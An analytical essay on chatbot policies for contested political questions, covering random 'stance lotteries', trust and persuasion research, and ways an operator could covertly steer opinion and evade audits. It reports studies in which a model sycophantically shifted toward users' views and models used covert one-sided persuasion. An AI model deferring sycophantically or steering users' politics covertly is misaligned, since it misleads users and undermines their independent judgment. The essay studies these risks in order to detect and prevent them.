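Conflicting passages also improved people's understanding of what they read, after the researchers adjusted for other differences such as how many passages were correct. Some participants said the disagreement made them stop and read more carefully. The benefit appeared with two passages but not with three. A design that reduces trust can therefore leave readers better informed, which a developer looking only at trust ratings would miss.

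In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) had 19 participants, nearly all of them students, each consider one question with a single GPT-4 reply, with ten replies at once, and with ten replies in which colours marked similar passages. Participants rated their trust, their workload and how human the system seemed, and none of the ratings differed significantly between the three displays. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't establish that variation is harmless.

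People who asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn got the same main answer every time, and one said in an interview that after such agreement they wouldn't even check Google. People with a logic puzzle about who has an elder brother got replies that disagreed. One of them said a single reply would have seemed trustworthy, but the disagreement suggested that the model had no idea what it was talking about.

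Agreement between replies can also mislead. Swoopes and colleagues reproduce ten replies to the puzzle, of which eight begin by naming the wrong person and two begin by naming the right one. Someone who counted the replies would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

A preliminary study by Kim and colleagues comes closest to ordinary use. They watched 16 people ask ChatGPT factual and mathematical questions and talk through their reasoning. Some saw it change its answer when they repeated a question or challenged it. One participant said they trusted it less and submitted a different answer, while another questioned it for three more rounds and found the correct one. But when participants repeated their tasks with follow-up prompts, their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in eight, while their answers changed in only three. One reason they gave for greater confidence was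 seeing the same answer several times.

### From factual questions to contested ones

All of these questions had checkable answers, except one in the study by Swoopes and colleagues. If a chatbot names different countries in two replies, at least one reply is wrong, so it makes sense to rely on the chatbot less. But two replies can recommend opposite policies on cars without either getting a fact wrong. A user who knows that informed people disagree about the ban has less reason to conclude that the chatbot is broken.

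The exception was a request for the most effective way to keep a healthy work-life balance. The four people who considered it were more comfortable with variety, and Swoopes and colleagues suggest that users may value different perspectives on subjective matters. One of the four tended to trust a larger set of replies because it always contained something they approved of. Another was bothered that the replies disagreed about whether to keep strict or flexible working hours. Four people's views on working hours are weak evidence about politics. The first person's reason also suggests a risk that readers may pick the reply they already like and trust the system more without learning anything from the others.

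The 23-point drop that Chen and colleagues measured may not hold for a stance lottery. The drop could be smaller on contested questions because users expect disagreement, or larger because they care more about the subject. It would probably also be smaller if the chatbot presented each reply as one side's case, as in a debating competition, because the two replies would then not contradict each other.

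Wording could also matter within an answer that presents several views. If people read in one paragraph that the ban will help shops and in the next that it will hurt them, they may take this for the kind of contradiction that reduced reliance in the experiments. Saying who expects each outcome, and why, should prevent this, although none of these researchers tested it.

### Whether readers see an answer as slanted

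The best evidence on balanced answers comes from Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, whose questions the *Washington Post* later reused. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes their method. Americans compared pairs of replies from different models, without knowing which model wrote which, and judged their political slant. They made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 per person. Most of the topics involved trade-offs between values, so this study deals directly with contested questions, unlike the experiments on inconsistency.

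Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as slanted towards Democratic views. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people perceived nearly every model's reply as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. They rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking may no longer hold.

The researchers also instructed models to be neutral, which made the replies more ambivalent. People perceived these replies as less slanted, with the largest change among Republicans. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction also increased users' satisfaction. A version of the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) specifies a modest increase in Republicans' reported interest in using the models.

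Perceived slant differs from both trust and reliance. A reader can think a reply leans left and still follow its advice on how to vote. Interest in future use is closer to trust, but it is a stated intention, and the researchers did not track what people later used. A reply that both parties find neutral can still be inaccurate. If the evidence on a question strongly favours one side, an honest summary may look slanted to people on the other.

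### Balance, agreement or a clear recommendation

People may like neutral replies because they value balance or because those replies are closer to their own views. The slant study can't easily separate these explanations. Most replies seemed left-leaning, so the neutrality instruction moved them towards Republicans' views and away from Democrats'. If people valued balance for its own sake, Democrats should also have become more interested in the models. The abstract mentions an increase only among Republicans, which fits a preference for agreement at least as well as a preference for balance.

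Törnberg and colleagues analysed an experiment in which Americans sorted themselves between Grok and Claude, and the way they did so gives some support to the same explanation. But participants were choosing between whole products, which also differ in style and reputation.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two recent findings by other researchers that also bear on this. Users preferred replies from models trained on users' preferences to replies from models that had no personalization or only had personal information in the prompt. And people adopted moral advice from AI less often when the reasons for it were bad. So people may like a system that fits them, but the argument for a recommendation still affects whether they follow it.

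In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after 71% of correct replies that contained only an answer, compared with 28% of those that added an explanation. A chatbot that replies only "people disagree" might be accurate but would probably also leave users wanting to ask more, though this is an inference from factual questions. None of these studies compared a balanced answer, an agreeable answer and a clear recommendation on the same contested question to see which one people trusted and which one they followed.

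### Trust after five days

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but many people use the same chatbot every day. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, a second group's had a summary of a long survey about the user, and a third group's had no personal information.

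In all three groups, people rated the chatbot as more competent, more useful and closer to them as the days passed. Each rating rose by an average of about 0.14 or 0.15 points a day, or a little over half a point between the first day and the fifth. Personalization made no reliable difference to any of these ratings. Familiarity alone seems to have increased people's feeling of trust, although the topic changed daily and the analysis included only people who finished the study.

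Participants also reported how willing they were to take the chatbot's advice. On the first day, willingness was 0.34 points lower in the memory group and 0.39 points lower in the survey group than among people with the ordinary chatbot. The researchers suggest that advice may feel intrusive from a system that seems to know too much too soon. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember and had only been told to personalize its replies, so the instruction itself may have made people less willing. Willingness rose in every group, and fastest in the survey group, whose gap had shrunk to about 0.2 points by the fifth day.

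To measure reliance, the researchers had participants judge the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household item, some of which were impossible. The groups did not differ reliably in how many impossible suggestions they accepted. This is mild evidence against the fear that personalization makes people follow bad advice. Because participants did the task only once, at the end, the results can't show whether reliance grew along with the ratings.

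The daily rise in trust means that the effect of a stance lottery could depend on when a user sees a contradiction. A user who sees one on the first day has had little time to build trust in the chatbot. After a month of good advice about other things, the same user might excuse the contradiction as a slip or feel more let down by it. Nobody in the relationship study encountered a deliberate reversal, so both reactions are guesses.

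### A lottery that stays hidden

If a stance lottery is hidden, each user sees what looks like an ordinary one-sided reply, with nothing in it that would lower a trust rating. On factual questions, people accepted about 80% of answers that came with an explanation. They would probably accept fewer political recommendations, because they more often have their own opinions about politics. Their trust would still be partly unwarranted, since they are likely to assume that the arguments determined the stance, which is the basis of the sincerity objection. The developer could therefore learn very little from good ratings for a hidden lottery about whether users understand what they are reading.

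### A lottery that users discover

Users can discover that the chatbot picks its stance at random by comparing replies, but not always. If it favours view A in 60% of conversations and view B in 40%, two residents who ask the same question get the same stance 52% of the time. Judging by the interviews, that agreement could make them more confident that the stance is correct. A user who asks three times, with a new draw each time, has a 35% chance of getting B at least twice. Most people in the experiment by Lee and colleagues followed the majority of three passages, so a careful user who checks three times could come away with the wrong idea of which view the chatbot usually gives.

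Users who notice a difference have to guess the cause. Suppose a supporter and an opponent of the ban compare replies. There is a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that each has received their own opinion back. They could then reasonably suspect the company of tailoring its answers to each user's politics, even though the answers were drawn at random.

The experiments support the prediction that users who see conflicting replies will rate the system lower and follow it less. Users may also lose trust in the company for concealing the policy, but that is only an inference. That loss of trust could extend to subjects on which the chatbot is reliable, such as medicine or arithmetic, and users would then ignore good answers because of a decision about contested questions.

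### A lottery that the company discloses

None of these experiments tested a disclosed stance lottery on political questions, but parts of them resemble disclosure. Lee and colleagues explained to participants why they would receive several passages, and conflicting passages still lowered their ratings of the AI. So an advance explanation may soften the effect of variation, but it doesn't remove it.

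One of the videos in the study by Chen and colleagues described language models as machines and explained how they generate text. People who watched it agreed with 87% of consistent replies and 57% of contradictory ones, a gap of 30 points compared with 23 across all participants. Overall, they relied on the replies about as much as people who saw no video. Learning how the system works seems to have made them more selective without making them distrust everything. A notice about a lottery might do the same if users discounted the reply's stance but still used its facts.

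Lower reliance on the stance would then be a success, because a random draw gives the user no reason to prefer one side. A company that judged the notice by satisfaction or repeat use could easily remove it for having that effect. The notice would also need to be in the reply itself, because few people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues opened a link.

A direct test would randomly assign people to a hidden lottery, a disclosed lottery, a multi-view answer, or a hidden lottery followed by a second reply with the opposite stance. Researchers would record how much participants trusted the system and whether they adopted its recommendation. They would also ask participants how many residents hold the other view and how the system chose its stance, to check whether their trust was warranted. The study would need about 350 people per group, or roughly 1,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of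 detecting a fall in reliance from 70% to 60% between two groups.

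## How each policy can be used to manipulate opinion

Under every policy, an operator controls what users read. "Operator" here means the developer, a business that runs a chatbot on the developer's model, or a government that pressures either. An operator who wants to change opinions can misuse any of the policies, though some kinds of misuse are much easier to detect than others.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. Such influence can be rational or manipulative. In rational persuasion, the aim is open, and the person changes her mind only if the evidence holds up when she examines it. Manipulation bypasses her reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

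If a chatbot tells a resident that air pollution fell by a quarter while the city centre was closed to cars, and she comes to support a ban, that is ordinary influence. It becomes manipulation if the operator wants the ban to pass and has the chatbot leave out the shops that lost customers. If the chatbot leaves them out because its training text rarely mentioned shops, the slant is unintended. The resident reads the same words in the last two cases and may change her mind just as much. An auditor who has only the text can find the slant but can't tell whether it was intended.

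*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a standard that doesn't depend on motive. It compares the effect of chatbots with that of deliberative polls, in which citizens study and discuss an issue before giving their opinions. In 4,088 conversations about 65 policy questions, the chatbots changed people's beliefs on many topics. The polls had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans, but the researchers found no evidence that the chatbots did.

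### How far one-sided chatbots move opinions

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans use one of three versions of GPT-3.5, with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or no added bias, without telling them which. In one task, participants divided a city's spare funds among four services, asked the chatbot for feedback and then revised their budgets. Democrats who used the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal version cut public safety's share by an average of 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

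In the other task, participants learned about obscure political topics. About four in five began by asking what the topic was, and only about 6% wanted the model's opinion, so the bias affected people who were looking for information. Participants who noticed the bias were influenced as much as those who didn't, although this is only a correlation.

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat for about six minutes with a chatbot that promoted Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their support on a 100-point scale before and after. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 1.51. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives about 2.3 points for the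 Harris chatbot and almost four for the Trump chatbot, so the two accounts disagree about which was more persuasive.

Both report much larger shifts, of about 10 points, among opposition voters in Canada and Poland. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the largest shift of all was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. People may be easier to persuade on a question like that than on a famous candidate.

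Policy questions are closer to what a stance lottery would cover. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK and 707 issues. Models simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved agreement with a statement by 8.34 points out of 100, compared with a control group. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.60. A single 200-word message moved it by about 7 points, which is probably a better guide to the effect of one reply. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

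Newer models are even more persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had an average effect of 13.9 points on ten British policy questions, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. Of the people who had opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart. When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

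There is less evidence on balanced chatbots. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed, or gave both sides. Of those who talked with the disagreeing chatbot, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 33% for the agreeing chatbot and 31% for the balanced one. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. Giving both sides seems to reduce a chatbot's influence without removing it, and some of the people who changed their minds after hearing both sides may have had good reasons.

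Nearly all of these chatbots had instructions to argue for a side, and the participants were mostly paid volunteers. An ordinary reply to a user who is half paying attention would probably have a smaller effect.

### From one reader to the average

Let d be the distance that a one-sided reply moves a reader towards its side. If the chatbot always argues for A, average opinion moves by d towards A. Under a 60/40 lottery, the two groups of readers move in opposite directions, so the average moves by

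0.6d − 0.4d = 0.2d

If d is 10 points, the average moves 10 points under the first policy and two under the second. But every reader in the lottery moves 10 points in one direction or the other. Two readers who start with the same opinion and draw opposite stances end up 20 points apart.

This calculation assumes that the cases for A and B are equally persuasive, that every reader moves by the same amount whatever she believed before, and that each person reads one reply and doesn't discuss it. The first assumption can easily fail. Suppose the case for A moves readers by 4 points and the case for B by 1.5, roughly the difference that Waldron reports between the Harris and Trump chatbots. A lottery that gives A only 40% of the replies then moves the average 0.7 points towards A (0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1.5).

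The second assumption is doubtful too. Science News reports that a chatbot had little effect on people who already supported its candidate. If a reply moves only the readers who disagree with it, always arguing for A moves the average by 0.4d, because only the 40% who hold B respond. Under the lottery, the shifts in the two directions cancel out. The table also includes a chatbot that tells each user what she already thinks. The gap is the distance between the average opinion of A's supporters and that of B's supporters.

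| Policy | Average, if everyone moves | Gap, if everyone moves | Average, if only those who disagree move | Gap, if only those who disagree move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | d towards A | Unchanged | 0.4d towards A | d narrower |
| 60/40 lottery | 0.2d towards A | Unchanged | Unchanged | d narrower |
| Each user's own view | 0.2d towards A | 2d wider | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last two rows have the same averages, and so would any other policy whose replies split 60/40 in total. A regulator who watched only average opinion could therefore miss a policy that was moving the two sides' opinions further apart.

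Repetition can also increase the shift. Suppose a user asks about the subject every month, 40% of each shift in her opinion survives to the next month, and the effects add up. If she always reads the case for A, her opinion settles about 1.7d from where it started. A lottery that stores her first draw has this effect because it shows her the same case every month, whereas one that draws again each month will sometimes move her opinion back.

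### What an operator can hide in a lottery

The simplest way to steer a lottery is to change its odds. If the operator announces 60/40 and secretly uses 65/35, the average push rises from 0.2d to 0.3d, and 50,000 more people in every million read the case for A. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs

n = [1.96√(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84√(0.65 × 0.35)]² / 0.05² ≈ 740

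independent answers. The 370 draws that are enough to estimate the odds to within five points would expose the change only about half the time. A change of one point, from 60% to 61%, would take about 18,800 answers to detect.

A fixed stance is far easier to spot than a slightly tilted lottery. If the operator claims to use a 60/40 lottery but the chatbot always argues for A, six answers are enough to raise suspicion, because an honest lottery gives six in a row for A less than 5% of the time. An operator who wants to avoid detection would therefore choose the slight tilt, and would tell anyone who complained about a single answer that it was due to chance.

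The operator can also keep the overall split exactly right and choose who gets which stance. Suppose a tenth of users live in a district where a close vote is coming. The operator gives 90% of them the case for A and lowers A's share to 56.7% everywhere else, so that A's overall share is still 60%. An auditor could detect this with about 20 answers from the district, but would have to know which district to test. An auditor who tests 50 groups separately should expect two or three false alarms even if stances are assigned at random. In the most complete version, the operator assigns every stance based on the user's profile and claims that the assignment is random.

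An operator can keep the odds and the draw honest but make the replies for one side weaker. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, it made about 12, and its effect was 4.2 points smaller. If A has a 60% share and the operator limits only B's replies in this way, the average moves by 0.6 × 13.9 − 0.4 × 9.7, or about 4.5 points, instead of 2.8. Secretly raising A's share to 65% instead would move it by about 4.2 points. An auditor who only counted stances would not notice the difference in quality.

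This doesn't take a large model. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9. An operator could select replies this way only when they argue for one side of an issue.

### Asking again until the answer fits

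Users can also defeat a lottery by asking repeatedly, if the software draws again for every request. The chance that a view with share p appears at least once in k tries is then 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In three tries, the 40% view has a chance of 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, and a view with a 10% share has a 27% chance.

Under the lottery, a user who keeps asking until she reads what she already believes ends up with a personalized answer, without any profile or memory. She may even find it more convincing because she thinks of it as the chatbot's judgment. A campaigner can do the same on purpose, then publish a screenshot of the one reply that endorses his side. The reply would be real, but people who saw it wouldn't know how many others he had thrown away.

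Storing one sampled answer for each user stops a campaigner from asking repeatedly to get a different answer within one account, but the campaigner can open another account. An answer that presents several views gives users much less reason to ask again, although anyone can still quote only half of it.

### Steering with several views in one answer

A multi-view answer can include every view and still favour one. Two true answers about the car ban could both pass a check for whether every view is included, yet favour opposite sides. The first opens with the fall in air pollution, gives two sentences to people who enjoy the quieter streets, and adds that some shopkeepers object. The second opens with the shops that lost customers, describes a villager who has no bus, and mentions the cleaner air at the end.

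In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a summary's emphasis by showing 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Compared with no AI summary, a summary that stressed benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and one that stressed harms made them less favourable by 0.27. The difference between the two summaries' effects was therefore about half a standard deviation.

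Moving the summary about harms from the middle of the page to the top added another 0.17, while moving the one about benefits made no reliable difference. Each summary stressed one side, so an answer that gives both sides should steer people less. The experiment did not vary the order of views within an answer.

A slanted multi-view answer can shift average opinion even if it has only a small effect on each reader, because everyone gets the same slant and no opposing answers offset it. If it moves each reader by two points, average opinion also moves by two points. A 60/40 lottery between opposing answers produces the same shift if each answer moves its readers ten points toward its side. The concern is the same as with monoculture, except that readers all get the same emphasis rather than the same stance.

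An operator could also manipulate opinion by giving percentages only when the majority is on its side. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research on AI summaries of social media discussions, in which users mistook polarized threads for balanced ones. Showing how many commenters agreed made users conform more to the majority. Stating that 60% of residents support the ban may therefore win it some extra support, while leaving the figure out may make opinion look evenly split. The figures are still worth giving, because users often need them. A rule that every answer includes them whenever a good survey exists would prevent the operator from choosing when to show them.

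Unintended slants make deliberate ones easier to hide. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the older models tested changed the framing of interviews and product reviews in about 15% of their summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5%. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) found that several models' news summaries contained more framing than summaries written by people, even where the wording was compatible with the facts. A fact-checker would pass such summaries, and an operator accused of steering opinion could truthfully say that models slant summaries by accident.

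### Personalization that confirms what users think

There is only weak evidence so far for the common worry that a chatbot will use what it knows about a person to find the argument that works on her. Across the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving models information about the user increased persuasion by only 0.43 points. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that messages tailored to individuals were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

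The greater risk may be that a model confirms what people already believe. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue against participants' opinions on controversial topics for at least ten minutes, then asked the model to rate its own agreement with the topic, given the conversation. On a five-point scale, the model's rating moved by an average of 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 when it knew the participant's background and opinions. The shift was usually towards the participant's view. Participants' own ratings changed by 0.87 and 0.93, not much more than the 0.75 among people who only read an opposing statement.

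Participants did not find the personalized version noticeably more sycophantic. A user could therefore think her opinion had withstood a serious challenge when the chatbot had simply deferred to her. An operator could exploit this to keep its supporters from changing their minds, and they would feel they had heard the other side.

Today's agreeable chatbots don't necessarily push people toward more extreme opinions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that an ordinary AI chat reduced polarization by 0.134 standard deviations, and it found no increase for any type of task, including subjective and moral ones. This is weaker evidence about a system designed to confirm its users' politics, or about the small tilt that the Princeton audit found when ChatGPT used its memory.

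### What the safeguards would detect

An operator can publish its odds, let users verify the draws, allow audits through real accounts, and disclose personalization. Each safeguard still leaves a different way to steer opinion.

| Safeguard | What it would detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published probabilities | A fixed stance, or odds far from the published ones | Small changes in the odds, targeted stances, weaker replies for one side |
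| Verifiable random draws | Any stance that doesn't match its draw, if someone checks | Weaker replies, unfairly chosen odds, users who ask again |
| Audits through real accounts | Stances or emphasis that follow users' opinions | Small effects, and questions or groups that the audit leaves out |
| Disclosure of personalization | Nothing by itself, but users know to compare answers | Personalization that the operator conceals |

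Publishing the probabilities of each answer mainly lets auditors check whether the operator keeps to them. Otherwise, an operator found to give one answer 65% of the time can say that was the plan. The operator should also publish the survey the probabilities are based on, its date and the list of excluded views, since it can use any of these to manipulate opinion while still matching the published probabilities.

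A verifiable draw removes the need for large samples. Before the user asks her question, the operator picks a secret number and sends her a digital fingerprint of it, which commits the operator to that number without revealing it. Her device then supplies its own random number. A public formula combines the two numbers into a value between 0 and 1, and any value below 0.6 selects A. After the reply, the operator reveals its secret number, and her device checks it against the fingerprint and repeats the calculation.

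Neither party can choose the result alone, and a single mismatch proves cheating. To raise A's share from 60% to 65%, an operator would have to override one in eight of the draws for B, or 500 draws among 10,000 users. If only 1% of users checked their draws, the chance of catching at least one override would be above 99%. The operator could still pretend that the connection had failed whenever it disliked a draw, so an auditor would also have to count failed requests. The calculation also confirms only which side the software selected, not whether the model argued as well for B as it would have for A.

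Targeting by profile is hard to detect without real users' accounts, like those in the Princeton audit. Volunteers in that audit could hide any part of an answer before sharing it. The same method could expose a false lottery. Under an honest 60/40 draw, 52% of users should read their own view. It would be suspicious if five users in a row did, since this would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

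A partial scheme is much harder to detect. Suppose the operator gives one user in ten the view that user already holds and draws honestly for the rest. The total stays at 60/40, and the share of users who read their own view rises only to about 57%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, an auditor would need about 850 users whose opinions are known. An operator could also recognize the audit's questions and draw honestly only for those, so auditors would have to keep changing the wording and the accounts.

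Disclosure protects users only if it gives them information they can use. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this with persuasive chatbots on 60 British policy issues. A label had little effect. A card shown before the conversation stated that the chatbot was meant to persuade and reproduced its instructions word for word. The card reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated two points or more. The researchers had picked issues on which AI is especially persuasive, so the benefit may be smaller on other issues.

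A notice that says "this answer uses your past conversations" is probably closer to the label than to the card. A more useful notice would tell the user what the system has inferred about her politics and offer the answer she would get without that inference. She could then see what personalization had changed, including the emphasis. This relies on an honest operator, since a false notice could make a slanted answer look neutral.

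None of these measures deals well with emphasis in a multi-view answer. Counting manipulative tricks wouldn't solve this either, since Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues found that how often a model used them did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds. A better check is to publish the standard answers and have people on each side read them. If everyone receives much the same text, a single shopkeeper can notice that it omits the lost customers, whereas she would need hundreds of other people's replies to notice that randomly chosen answers favored one side.
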